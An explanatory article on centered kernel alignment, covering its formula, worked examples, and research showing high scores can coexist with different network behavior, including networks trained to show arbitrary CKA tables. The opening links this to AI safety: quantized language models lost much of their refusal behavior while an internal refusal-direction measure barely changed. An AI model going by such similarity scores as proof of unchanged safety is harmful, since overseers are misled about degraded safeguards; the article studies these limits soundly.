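# When centered kernel alignment stays high but neural networks behave differently

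## What centered kernel alignment measures

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similarly two neural networks, or two layers of one network, arrange the same inputs internally. Since 2019 researchers have used it to compare networks that differ in size, design or training data, and they often take a high score as a sign that two networks work the same way. Many of these comparisons bear on whether engineers can rely on tests of one network when they use another with similar internals, or when they use a changed version of the same network whose internals look much the same.

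The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary European code for companies that build general-purpose AI (GPAI), already contains a version of this idea, based on other evidence. It has a category for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To place a new model there, a company must foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise, the model must score no higher than the reference on light-weight benchmarks, and the company must know of no difference in architecture, capabilities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. None of these conditions requires comparing what happens inside the two models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organization FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three sizes of a model at once and has less to do for the other two if it can show that one is safe.

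Even versions of the same model can behave differently. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 versions of six language models, most of them quantized, meaning that their weights are stored in fewer bits so that they can run on cheaper hardware. In nine versions, text quality stayed within two percentage points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. For some of the models, Kadadekar also measured the direction in activation space associated with refusal. In every quantized version examined, that direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 to the original, and the similarity did not distinguish the versions that had become dangerous from the rest. This is not a test of CKA, because a single direction is much less than a whole representation, but it shows a similar problem, in which an internal measurement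 barely changes while behavior changes a lot.

### From activations to a score

A layer's representation of a set of inputs, such as photographs, is a matrix X with one row per input and one column per neuron. Each entry is one neuron's output for one input. A layer in a second network gives another matrix, Y, for the same inputs in the same order. The two matrices can't be meaningfully compared by subtracting one from the other, because they may have different numbers of columns and there is no reason to expect the seventh neuron in one network to correspond to the seventh in the other.

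CKA avoids the problem by comparing pairs of inputs. Within one network, the inner product of two rows (the sum of the products of their matching entries) is large when those two inputs produce similar, strong activations. The Gram matrix, XXᵀ, contains these inner products for every pair of inputs. It has one row and one column per input, however many neurons the layer has, so the Gram matrices of any two networks have the same size.

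Before computing it, one centers the representation, subtracting from each column its average over the inputs. Without this step, an offset that all inputs share would dominate every inner product. Linear CKA is then

    CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F × ‖YᵀY‖_F)

where ‖·‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator looks like a comparison of neurons, since YᵀX has one entry for each pair of neurons from the two networks. But Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, the paper that brought CKA to neural networks, point out that it equals the sum of the products of matching entries in the two Gram matrices. CKA is therefore the cosine similarity between the two centered Gram matrices, each read as one long list of numbers; *SOTAlign* (2026) gives a short proof. The numerator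 is a square, so the score cannot fall below 0. It reaches 1 only when one Gram matrix is a multiple of the other.

The formula predates its use on neural networks. Statisticians know it as the RV coefficient, from 1976, and it matches a coefficient that Ledyard Tucker proposed in 1951. Other versions replace the inner product with another kernel, which is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs. Kornblith and colleagues found that the linear version and a common nonlinear one gave similar results in most of their experiments. Nearly everyone since has used the linear version, and "CKA" without qualification means linear CKA.

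### A worked example

Take four photographs and a layer with two neurons. The first neuron responds to the animal and the second to the setting.

| Input | X, raw | X, centered | Y, centered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat indoors | (5, 3) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Cat outdoors | (5, 1) | (2, −1) | (1, −2) |
| Dog indoors | (1, 3) | (−2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Dog outdoors | (1, 1) | (−2, −1) | (−1, −2) |

The columns of the raw X average 3 and 2, and subtracting these averages centers X. In the Gram matrix of X, the row for "cat indoors" is (5, 3, −3, −5), so the nearest other photograph is the other cat. In the Gram matrix of Y, the same row is (5, −3, 3, −5), so the nearest is the dog in the same setting. Both networks encode the animal and the setting, but the animal makes a larger difference in X and the setting makes a larger difference in Y.

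XᵀX has 16 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √(16² + 4²) = √272. YᵀY has 4 and 16 on its diagonal and the same norm. YᵀX has 8 and 8 on its diagonal, so the numerator is 64 + 64 = 128. CKA is 128/272, or about 0.47. Multiplying the two Gram matrices entry by entry and adding the products gives the same numerator. The two rows for "cat indoors" contribute 25 − 9 − 9 + 25 = 32, and so does each of the other three pairs of rows.

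### What the score ignores, and why

If we swap the two neurons of X, flip the sign of one and multiply everything by ten, the new representation still has a CKA of exactly 1 with the old one. Rotations and reflections, including reordering the neurons, don't change the score because they preserve all inner products. Uniform scaling doesn't change it because the denominator cancels the scale factor, and constant shifts don't change it because centering removes them.

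CKA is not invariant to every invertible linear map. In the example, Y is such a map of X, with the first neuron halved and the second doubled. Redundancy can also change the score, as *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes for duplicated and rescaled features. A network made up of X's first neuron and four identical copies of its second has no information that X lacks, yet its CKA with X is 0.86.

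There is a good argument for a measure that ignores all of these maps, because the next layer can undo them. Suppose the next layer multiplies the representation X by a weight matrix W. If X is replaced by XA, for some invertible matrix A, and W by A⁻¹W, the product stays the same. For example, a layer after Y that doubles its weight on the first neuron and halves its weight on the second computes the same thing as the layer after X. The two networks then produce the same output, even though the CKA between X and Y is 0.47.

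Kornblith and colleagues knew this argument and rejected it for three reasons. The first is a theorem that applies when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, say 100 of each. If no input's row of activations is a linear combination of the others, some invertible linear map turns this representation into any other of the same kind and width, so a measure that ignores such maps must give them all the same score. Some convolutional networks (the standard design for images at the time) do have layers with more neurons than there are training examples. Second, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, learns faster along directions in which the inputs vary a lot, so stretching a representation changes what the network goes on to learn even when a later layer could undo the stretch. Third, networks trained from different random starts share their large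 principal components, the directions along which their activations vary most, and a measure that ignores stretching would miss this similarity.

These reasons concern how networks learn and what tends to recur across them. They do not address the point about outputs, and a choice that suits studying training may not work for predicting behavior.

### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues wanted a measure that could find corresponding layers in different networks. They trained ten convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The networks had the same design and differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they then asked which layer of another was most similar. With a good measure, that should be the layer in the same position.

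| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression from one layer to the other | 45.4% |
| The numerator of CKA without the normalization | 22.2% |
| SVCCA (canonical correlation after dropping small principal components) | 9.9–15.1% |
| Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) | 1.4–10.6% |

The ranges reflect two ways of turning a set of correlations into one number. The gap was narrower on transformers, the design behind today's language models. Every measure did reasonably well there, and a form of CCA was among the slightly better ones.

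The same paper had other results that made CKA look informative about what networks do. When the team repeated a network's layers eight times, CKA showed that more than half of the layers were nearly the same as the last one. Those layers contributed little, since classifiers trained on each layer in turn stopped improving less than halfway through, and the whole network was less accurate than the original (91.9% against 94.1%).

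This record explains why CKA spread. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) lists some of the conclusions that others had drawn with it, including that vision transformers and convolutional networks represent images in strikingly different ways, and that deeper layers are mainly responsible when a network forgets an old task while learning a new one. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) calls linear CKA "arguably the most popular similarity measure" in machine learning. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) still uses CKA as a standard point of comparison, and proves that it has no unbiased estimator, meaning that no formula applied to a limited sample gives the true value on average.

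The matching test shows only that a layer's counterpart scores higher than the other layers do, among networks of the same design trained on the same task and data. It does not show what a score of 0.9 implies about two networks' outputs, and Kornblith and colleagues did not set out to show this. They called measuring similarity "an ill-defined problem" because it is not clear which aspects of a representation a measure should capture.

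### What "function" can mean

"Behave the same way" is no better defined. Researchers who compare a similarity score with function have used at least six yardsticks:

- Accuracy, the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly.
- Agreement rate, the share of inputs on which two networks predict the same class, whether or not it is the right one.
- Robustness, meaning how well a network keeps its accuracy when someone alters the inputs, often imperceptibly, in order to cause mistakes.
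- Out-of-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs unlike those in the training data.
- What a probe can read. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a frozen representation to find out what information it makes available.
- Whether layers can be exchanged, so that the early layers of one network work with the later layers of another once a small trained map joins them. This is called stitching.

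Two networks can match on one of these measures and differ on another. For example, two networks with 90% accuracy agree on every input if they make the same mistakes, but on only 80% of inputs if they never make mistakes on the same input. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such measures, adds that agreement on one set of inputs may only show that the inputs were easy, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to reveal differences.

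Measures of functional similarity also differ in which part of a network they test. Accuracy and agreement depend on the head, the part after the compared layer that turns its representation into an output. A probe replaces the head with a new one. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) calls two representations functionally similar if they would lead to equivalent predictions given perfect heads that extract everything available. *KLAS* (2026), a paper on joining networks, uses the same phrase for whether a stitched network keeps the original output behavior of the network that supplied the later layers. A deployed model keeps its existing head, so its outputs can change even when a new head could recover the same information. For example, suppose the head reads "cat" from a positive first neuron. Rotating the representation X from the earlier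 example by 180 degrees without changing this head makes the network label every cat a dog and every dog a cat. CKA with the original is still 1, and a new probe would find nothing missing.

### When the score and the behavior come apart

Critics of CKA have reported that the score can change while a network's function stays the same. They have also reported a separate result, easily confused with the first, in which the score stays high while the function changes.

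Davari and colleagues showed that CKA can change while function stays stable. They recorded the last hidden layer of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 training images, then shifted the points of one class away from the rest in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and shifted representations soon fell to about 0, although a single linear classifier still classified both with more than 90% accuracy. Moving just one of the 10,000 points far enough could also lower the score. The stretched representation Y, which scored 0.47, is a smaller example of the same effect.

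Results like these show that a low score does not prove that two networks work differently. They also show that the score can change independently of function, which is a reason to doubt that it measures function at all. They do not refute the claim that networks with a high score behave alike, because the scores in these cases were low.

A high score together with different behavior would refute that rule, and the four photographs also provide an example of this. Deleting the second neuron of X removes the setting and leaves only the animal. XᵀX still has norm √272, the reduced representation has norm 16, and the numerator is 16² = 256, so CKA is 256/(16√272) ≈ 0.97. A head that sorts cats from dogs works as before, but no head can now tell indoors from outdoors. Whether 0.97 counts as "the same" depends on which of the two tasks the user cares about, which CKA does not take into account.

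One such example is enough to show that a high score does not guarantee matching behavior, but it does not show how often high-scoring networks behave differently among those that people actually train. Klabunde and colleagues write in their survey that "one generally cannot expect functional and representational measures to correlate". They do hold that if two networks clearly differ in function, and the final classification layer does not account for it, their representations must differ at some layer. CKA can still give almost no weight to that difference, as with the missing neuron in the example.

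## Why a score near 1 leaves room for a different function

In the photograph example, a network lost one of its two neurons and still scored 0.97 against the original. Wide layers can lose much more and score higher. The reason is in the formula and is easiest to see in terms of principal components.

### Directions count by the square of their variance

Take a centered representation A and rotate it so that each column is one principal component. The rotation leaves CKA unchanged and makes AᵀA diagonal. Its diagonal entries, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, are the variances along the components, up to a common factor that cancels later. Now delete some of the components and call the result B. The matrix BᵀA contains λᵢ for each component that survives and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator of CKA is the sum of the surviving λᵢ². The denominator is the square root of that same sum times the square root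 of the sum over all components. Dividing gives

    CKA(A, B) = √( sum of λᵢ² over kept components / sum of λᵢ² over all components )

The photographs have variances of 4 and 1, and √(16/17) gives 0.97 again.

Now take a layer with 100 directions, one with variance 100 and 99 with variance 1. Deleting the 99 small directions removes 99 of the 199 units of variance, about half. But it removes only 99 of the 10,099 units of squared variance, so CKA is √(10,000/10,099), or about 0.995. The same loss looks very different when the variance is spread evenly:

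| Variances in the original | Deleted directions | Variance lost | CKA with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 (the photographs) | the 1 | 20% | 0.970 |
| 100 directions of 1 | half of them | 50% | 0.707 |
| One of 100 and 99 of 1 | the 99 | 50% | 0.995 |
| One of 100 and 1,000 of 1 | the 1,000 | 91% | 0.953 |

Whether deleting these directions changes the network's function depends on the head. Suppose the head outputs "yes" when the activation along the 57th direction is positive, and "no" otherwise. B lacks that direction, so the head gives the same output for every input, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50% if the two answers are equally common. A new head would do no better if the deleted directions are independent of the one that remains. A head can easily depend on a low-variance direction, because a large weight makes up for the small variance.

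Deletion is the simplest case of a general pattern. For any two representations, CKA is a normalized sum over all pairs of principal components, one from each. Each pair contributes the squared overlap between the two components' patterns of activation across the inputs, multiplied by both variances. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, use this form to show that when random noise of the same variance replaces one component, CKA with the original is roughly the share of squared variance that the other components hold. Unlike with deletion, there is no square root, because the noise's variance still counts in the denominator. In the layer with 100 directions, replacing one of the small ones with noise lowers CKA by 1/10,099, or about 0.0001.

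They compare this with the normalized Bures similarity, a relative of CKA that depends on the variances themselves and not on their squares. The same change lowers the Bures score by 1/199, about fifty times as much as it lowers CKA. The Bures similarity is closely related to the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which is the distance that remains between two representations after one is rotated to match the other as closely as possible. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) proves that these two approaches are essentially the same, and stresses that CKA, though superficially similar, uses a different geometry.

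CKA's weighting of directions by variance was deliberate, or at least known. Kornblith and colleagues derive CKA from canonical correlation analysis, which did badly in their layer-matching test. Canonical correlation rates a direction by how well it correlates with some direction in the other network, however little it varies. Adding a penalty κ gives a direction with variance λ the weight λ/(λ + κ). With κ = 0, every direction has weight 1. With κ = 10, a direction of variance 100 has weight 0.91 and a direction of variance 1 has weight 0.09. As κ grows without limit, the weights become proportional to the variances and the normalized measure becomes CKA. CKA therefore gives low-variance directions the least relative weight of any measure in this family.

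Cloos and colleagues also started with random noise and gradually adjusted it to make it more similar to electrode recordings from monkeys. As they did so, they trained classifiers to read the details of the monkeys' task from the adjusted noise. In one dataset, the monkeys had to attend to either the color or the motion of a field of dots. Even when CKA was near its maximum, a classifier identified which one the monkey was attending to less accurately from the adjusted noise than from the real recordings. The adjusted noise reproduced the largest principal component early, but the smaller ones only at very high scores. When the team adjusted data to reach chosen values of two measures at once, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but Procrustes scores could still vary widely when CKA was high.

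These data were synthetic and did not come from a trained network. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted components from the language model BERT, and CKA was slow to fall there too.

### Moving one input in ten thousand

CKA is also an average over inputs, and a network can treat a few inputs quite differently without much effect on an average.

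Suppose a layer represents n inputs as vectors of length 1, scattered evenly in all directions of a d-dimensional space. The n diagonal entries of the Gram matrix equal 1. The other roughly n² entries are inner products between unrelated vectors, and their squares average 1/d. The squared entries therefore add up to about n + n²/d, or n(n + d)/d.

Now move one input to a new position at right angles to its old one, keeping its length. Its diagonal entry is still 1. Its inner products with the other inputs fill one row and one column of the matrix, about 2n entries, and each used to contribute about 1/d to the sum. The old and new values are now unrelated, so their products average to zero and the numerator of CKA loses 2n/d. The norms in the denominator hardly change. Dividing the loss by n(n + d)/d gives

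    drop in CKA ≈ 2 / (n + d)

For 10,000 inputs and 512 dimensions this is 2/10,512, which leaves a score of about 0.9998.

The same reasoning works for any number of moved inputs. If k of them move independently, only the pairs in which neither input has moved keep their contribution, and so do the diagonal entries. The score becomes

    CKA ≈ (nd + (n − k)²) / (n(n + d))

Moving 100 of the 10,000 inputs lowers the score to about 0.98, and moving 500 lowers it to 0.91. Moving all of them lowers it to 0.05, the score two unrelated representations of this size would have.

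The hundred inputs could be every picture of one uncommon road sign, moved to where the head classifies them as a different sign. The agreement rate between the two networks would drop by only one percentage point, so it can also hide rare failures. But an agreement rate of 99% means that one prediction in a hundred has changed, while a CKA of 0.98 does not determine how many have. Turning every input's representation by about 8 degrees, each in its own random direction, also gives a CKA of 0.98, since the cosine of 8 degrees is about 0.99 and the score depends on its square. Many heads would give nearly the same answers after that change, while the answers for the hundred relocated inputs could all be wrong.

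Real activations are unevenly scattered and differ in length. An input's weight in the score grows with the length of its activation vector, so a single long vector can dominate. In the setting above, moving one input to a position 20 times as far from the center as the others would lower CKA to about 0.74. This is why Davari and colleagues could lower the score by moving one image out of 10,000. A change in one prediction can lower CKA by 0.0002 or by 0.26, depending on how far the input's activation moves.

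Computing CKA on only the inputs of interest can also give a misleadingly high score if there are few of them. With 100 inputs in 512 dimensions, the diagonal entries outweigh all the others, and the last formula gives 512/612, or 0.84, even if all 100 inputs have moved to unrelated positions. A high score on a subset is weak evidence of similarity unless the subset contains many more inputs than the representation has dimensions. Rare inputs are hard to collect in such numbers.

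### The head, and inputs outside the sample

CKA is calculated only from the activations at the layers being compared, so it doesn't measure what later layers do with them. If an engineer freezes a network up to some layer and retrains the rest, CKA between the original and retrained networks at that layer is exactly 1, even if their outputs differ.

Comparing a later layer helps only partly. At the output layer, each column holds the network's score for one class. CKA stays at 1 even if every column moves to a different position, although the network's predictions would then never match the original's. Anyone who has the outputs can compare predictions directly.

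CKA also covers only a layer's activations on the chosen sample, so two networks with identical activations there can differ on other inputs. Suppose two networks are identical except that one has an extra neuron, which stays at zero unless a small yellow square appears in the picture and then pushes the head toward a particular class. If no picture in the sample contains a yellow square, the neuron adds a column of zeros to the activation matrix. This leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, so the score is 1.

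A larger sample reduces a different kind of error, the gap between the score on the sample and the score over the whole population. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) gives a bound on this gap for kernel alignment, which is CKA without the centering step. For n random inputs, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the yellow square never occurs in that population, the bound doesn't cover it, however large n is.

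### A proof that similarity is sufficient

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Antonio Almudévar and Alfonso Ortega prove that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. This looks like the opposite conclusion, because if it applied to CKA, a high score would be good evidence about behavior.

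Representational and functional similarity are both defined relative to a family of allowed maps, such as all linear maps, or only rotations combined with a change of scale. Two representations are representationally similar under that family if one allowed map turns the first into the second without loss and another turns the second back into the first. They are functionally similar for a task if stitching works in both directions, meaning that each network's head does as well with the other network's representation, after an allowed map is applied, as with its own.

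If an allowed map turns network 1's representation exactly into network 2's, then network 2's head gets the same numbers as usual for every input and gives its usual outputs. This holds for any task that depends only on the input. The argument's only technical condition is that the family of allowed maps is closed under composition, meaning that applying one allowed map after another is also an allowed map.

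The result also ranks tasks by how detailed they are. Functional similarity on a detailed task guarantees functional similarity on any coarser version, because the detailed answers can be merged into the coarser ones. Almudévar and Ortega checked this on CIFAR-100, a set of images whose 100 classes fall into 20 larger groups. Similarity on the 20 groups was at least as high as on the 100 classes, apart from rare violations near the top of the scale, which they attributed to training noise. Reconstructing the input is the most detailed task, and they call similarity on it representational similarity.

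Testing the main claim required a score that could fall between 0 and 1. The study used R², the share of one representation's variance that the best allowed map can predict from the other, computed in both directions, and took the lower value. It measured functional similarity as the accuracy of the stitched network divided by that of the network that supplied the head. It compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained or downloaded vision models, which covered 14 architectures and six image datasets. As R² approached 1, the probability that the accuracy ratio exceeded 0.95 also approached 1 for each of the three families of maps tested. High accuracy ratios were also common when R² was low, as one would expect if representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity.

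Taking the lower result of the two stitching directions matters because stitching can work in one direction and fail in the other. In the example with 100 directions, dropping the small directions from A gives B, so a head built for B works with A's representation. A head built for A fails with B's representation, because no map can restore what B lacks. Stitching between trained networks was often lopsided in the same way, which testing in only one direction would not have shown.

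### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee of "functional similarity" covers only network 2's head joined to network 1's representation through a map chosen for that purpose. It places no constraint on network 1's own head, so the two networks can still behave differently. In the experiments, the linear stitching maps were also trained on the class labels, so they could have learned some of the task as well as how to translate between the two representations.

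An accuracy ratio is also a looser standard than agreement on individual inputs. If the original network is 90% accurate and the stitched one is 85.5% accurate, the ratio is 0.95, but the two could disagree on as many as 24.5% of inputs.

A more basic limit is that the proof requires a lossless map, with R² of exactly 1. Just below 1, R² shares CKA's weakness in a milder form. Deleting one small direction from the 100-direction layer leaves R² at 0.995, but a head that uses that direction fails completely. The experiments found no sign that this is common among very similar layers, which is some evidence that it isn't. One likely reason is that all the models learned from labels, which tends to make differences between classes a large part of the variation, particularly in late layers. A head trained on the same labels then depends mostly on large directions. The accuracy figures would not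 have revealed a rarer behavior that depends on a small direction.

The argument involves CKA only through a correlation. Across pairs of layers in simple fully connected networks, CKA closely tracked the explained-variance score (with rotations and scaling as the allowed maps). The R² of 0.937 describes the relation between the two measures, not the match between two layers. The comparison left out convolutional networks, because CKA ignores the spatial layout that their stitching maps preserve, and the study included no transformers. Almudévar and Ortega call CKA an empirical proxy, not a strict theoretical estimator.

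A close fit over the whole range from 0 to 1 is little evidence of a close fit in the top few hundredths. In the 100-direction example, CKA between A and B is 0.995, but the explained-variance score is 100/199, or about 0.50, because the best map from B back to A recovers only the one large direction. So the guarantee does not extend to CKA, because CKA can be almost 1 when the condition for the guarantee is far from satisfied.

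### How close to 1 is close enough

*Contravariance Theory* includes a result that CKA sufficiently close to 1 implies high similarity by a scaled version of Procrustes and by ridge regression, a form of linear prediction. If one scales both Gram matrices to have norm 1, the squared distance between them is 2(1 − CKA), so a CKA near 1 makes this distance small. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) bounds the Procrustes distance in terms of the distance between such matrices.

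In a wide layer, however, "sufficiently close" to 1 can mean very close. If a layer has 512 directions, one with variance 4,599 and the rest with variance 1, deleting the 511 small directions removes 10% of the variance, but CKA with the original layer is still 0.99999. Researchers usually report CKA to two or three decimal places, so the deletion wouldn't show. When the variance is spread more evenly, a lower score can be just as informative, so no single threshold works for every layer.

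*Contravariance Theory* also gives a reason to expect fewer such cases in networks with no spare capacity. Its main theorem applies to two networks that solve the same task and whose representations match exactly, up to a linear map and a shift, at two adjacent layers. If the task requires a certain share of the neurons in the earlier layer, at least that share must match individual neurons in the other network, up to scale. Harder tasks require a larger share, so the choice of similarity measure should matter less. A softer version of the theorem allows small errors in the match, but it still assumes a linear match rather than a high CKA. The strongest form of the result also doesn't cover networks with many redundant neurons.

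### A bound on stitching error

Insulla and colleagues approach the same problem through error. They ask how much worse a stitched network can be than the end model, the network that supplies the later layers, and they describe their answer as a bound by kernel alignment. In slightly rearranged form it is

    √(stitched error) ≤ √(end model's error) + κ × √(unexplained variance)

The errors are average squared errors. The front model is the network that supplies the early layers, and the unexplained variance is the part of the end model's representation that linear regression cannot predict from the front model's. The number κ (unrelated to the penalty above) limits the head's sensitivity, so that moving its input by some distance moves its output by at most κ times that distance. The theorem assumes that such a limit exists and that the stitching map is linear.

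The quantity in the bound depends on the variances of the end model's directions without squaring them, so it is a measure like the explained-variance score of Almudévar and Ortega and not CKA, despite its name. When both heads are linear, the bound is hardly needed, because Insulla and colleagues show that the stitched network does exactly as well as the front model with its own best head. The stitched network's performance therefore measures how useful the front model's representation is, not how similar the two representations are.

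The bound permits large errors in the 100-direction layer. Suppose the task is to output the activation along the 57th direction, which A's head does without error and with κ = 1. Stitching B into that head leaves 99 units of variance unexplained, so the theorem allows a squared error of up to 99. The real error is 1, the same as answering zero every time, so the bound is correct but allows an error 99 times larger.

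To guarantee an error below 0.1 in this example, the unexplained variance would have to be under 0.1 out of 199, so R² would have to exceed 0.9995. The required R² rises with the head's sensitivity, κ, which CKA does not measure.

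## Networks trained to show a chosen CKA score

The 100-direction layer is an arithmetic example, and a trained network might never look like it. Davari and colleagues trained real networks toward CKA scores chosen in advance and found that the networks mostly did not get worse at their task.

### A target for every pair of layers

The scores form a table, M, in which the entry M[i, j] is the CKA between layers i and j of one network on the same images. Researchers often draw such tables as heat maps and use them to compare architectures. The table doesn't directly measure how similar two networks are, because every entry compares layers within one network.

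Davari and colleagues started from a convolutional network that they had trained on CIFAR-10. They chose a target table and trained for 30 more passes through the data with this loss:

    loss = distillation loss + λ × Σ ln cosh(M[i, j] − target[i, j])

The distillation loss is small when the network's outputs match those of the original network on the same images. The CKA term adds up, over all pairs of layers, ln cosh of the gap between the CKA score and its target. This function grows like the square of the gap when the gap is small and like the gap itself when it is large, so a single score far from its target doesn't dominate the sum.

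The procedure started the weight λ at 500 and adjusted it during training. Whenever accuracy on validation images had fallen by more than a set tolerance, it multiplied λ by 0.8, which gave more weight to the original outputs. Otherwise it divided λ by 0.8, which gave more weight to matching the target table. The resulting network is as close to the target table as the tolerance allows.

The team tried three targets: a high score between the first and last layers, high scores between all layers, and low scores between all layers. The table gives accuracy on test images, in percent.

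| Network and version of CKA | Before | First and last raised | All raised | All lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, linear | 85.9 | 85.4 | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| Convolutional, linear, trained on labels instead of the original outputs | 85.9 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 85.4 |
| Convolutional, RBF, bandwidth 0.2 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.4 | 85.3 |
| Convolutional, RBF, bandwidth 0.4 | 85.9 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 81.7 |
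| Convolutional, RBF, bandwidth 0.8 | 85.9 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 84.3 |
| Vision transformer, linear | 88.7 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 85.2 |

Under an RBF kernel, two inputs are similar only if they lie close together. The bandwidth, given here as a fraction of the median distance between inputs, sets how close they must be.

Raising the scores never reduced accuracy by more than 0.6 percentage points. Lowering them sometimes reduced it much more. The vision transformer's error rate rose from 11.3% to 14.8%, and one of the RBF runs lost more than four points. So, at least with this method, one can push layers apart only so far without hurting accuracy. But for people who rely on high scores, it is more worrying that one can raise them with so little loss of accuracy.

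To show how freely CKA scores could be chosen, the team also used pictures of a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword as targets. The trained networks' CKA heat maps closely resembled the pictures, and accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%. Allowing a larger loss of accuracy made the resemblance closer.

These results weaken one of the inferences that made CKA attractive. Kornblith and colleagues had found that layers with nearly the same representation as the last layer contributed little to accuracy, so high CKA scores seemed to identify redundant layers. In a network trained to have high scores everywhere, most layers would look redundant, but the accuracy is the same as before. Davari and colleagues don't report removing any of those layers, which would show whether they contribute anything.

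### Wide networks with a thin network's table

Earlier work had linked certain patterns in these tables, including large blocks of similar layers, to very wide networks. Davari and colleagues therefore trained wide versions of ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer image network, to produce the same table as the normal-width version. The patterns typical of wide networks disappeared. Accuracy went from 93.9% to 93.3% at double width, from 93.7% to 94.1% at four times the width, and from 93.7% to 93.2% at five times. Changes this small in both directions look like ordinary variation between training runs.

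The team also recomputed the new tables on microscope scans of lymph-node tissue, which have little in common with CIFAR-10, and the wide networks' tables still resembled the thin network's.

The same experiment on VGG, an older convolutional design, included a network ten times as wide as the thin one. Its accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 92.0% when it was trained to match the CKA table of the thin network, which had an accuracy of 85.9%. Two networks can therefore have similar tables even when their accuracies differ by six points. The experiment did not measure CKA between the two networks, so it does not show that their CKA was high.

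### Was anything measured besides accuracy?

Davari and colleagues tested the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test images with added fog, blur, noise and other corruptions. Out-of-distribution accuracy of this kind also barely changed. It averaged 66.0% for the original network, 65.7% with the first and last layers made similar, 66.0% with all layers made similar and 65.5% with all layers made dissimilar.

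They do not report how often the networks agree. Two networks with accuracies of 85.9% and 85.4% could agree on anywhere from 71.3% to 99.5% of the images. The distillation loss makes high agreement likely because it directly rewards matching outputs. That reason does not apply to the runs that used labels, where the loss rewarded only correct answers. They also do not report robustness to deliberately altered inputs.

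The experiment was designed to change the CKA score without changing the network's behavior, and by the available measures it succeeded. This is good evidence that one can set the score independently of function. The manipulated networks behaved much like the original, so they are not an example of two networks that score high and behave differently.

The manipulated network with high CKA between its first and last hidden layers may be an example of representations that score as similar but differ greatly in what a linear classifier can read from them. The last hidden layer feeds a single linear output layer that classifies about 85% of images correctly, so a linear probe there could do about as well. A probe on the first layer, which is only one convolution away from the pixels, would very probably do much worse. Training probes on both layers would settle this.

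### What happens when a group of inputs moves

Davari and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain how training can change the scores so cheaply. Take a centered representation X of n inputs. Leave a share ρ of the inputs in place, and move all the others by the same distance c in the same direction v, a vector of length 1. After centering again, the new representation is

    Y = X + c u vᵀ

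where u is a column with the entry ρ for each input that moved and −(1 − ρ) for each input that stayed. When c is large, the term c²uuᵀ dominates the Gram matrix of Y. The score then approaches the cosine similarity between XXᵀ and uuᵀ, which is ‖Xᵀu‖² / (‖XXᵀ‖_F × ‖u‖²).

Each part of this fraction is easy to compute. Let m be the average activation of the inputs that stayed. Since X is centered, Xᵀu = −nρm. The squared length of u is nρ(1 − ρ), and ‖XXᵀ‖_F is n times the square root of the sum of λᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal components. Putting these together gives

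    CKA(X, Y) → ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖² / √(sum of λᵢ²)

The limit doesn't depend on the direction v or the distance c, so the direction can be any one, including one that has no effect on later layers. It also doesn't matter which group moves, because after centering, moving one group to the right is the same as moving the other to the left. If a single input out of 10,000 moves and we take it as the group ρ, the first factor is about 1/10,000 and the limit is usually close to 0.

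The limit can be calculated by hand for the team's artificial test. They drew 10,000 points from a unit cube in 1,000 dimensions and another 10,000 from an identical cube whose center was 1.1 away along the first axis. They then moved the second cube in a random direction. Here ρ is ½ and the first cube's center is 0.55 from the overall average, so ‖m‖² is about 0.30. The variance is 1/12 along 999 axes and about 0.39 along the first, so the square root of the sum of the squared variances is about 2.66. The limit is therefore 0.30/2.66, or about 0.11.

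In the experiment, CKA quickly fell below 0.2, consistent with the algebra. Davari and colleagues were surprised that fairly small shifts were enough. By that algebra, a shift of 13, the typical distance between two points in the same cube, should already lower the score to about 0.17. The RBF version also fell below 0.2, except at the smallest bandwidth, where it didn't change. At that bandwidth it captures only very local relationships, and the team notes that it is much less informative in other uses.

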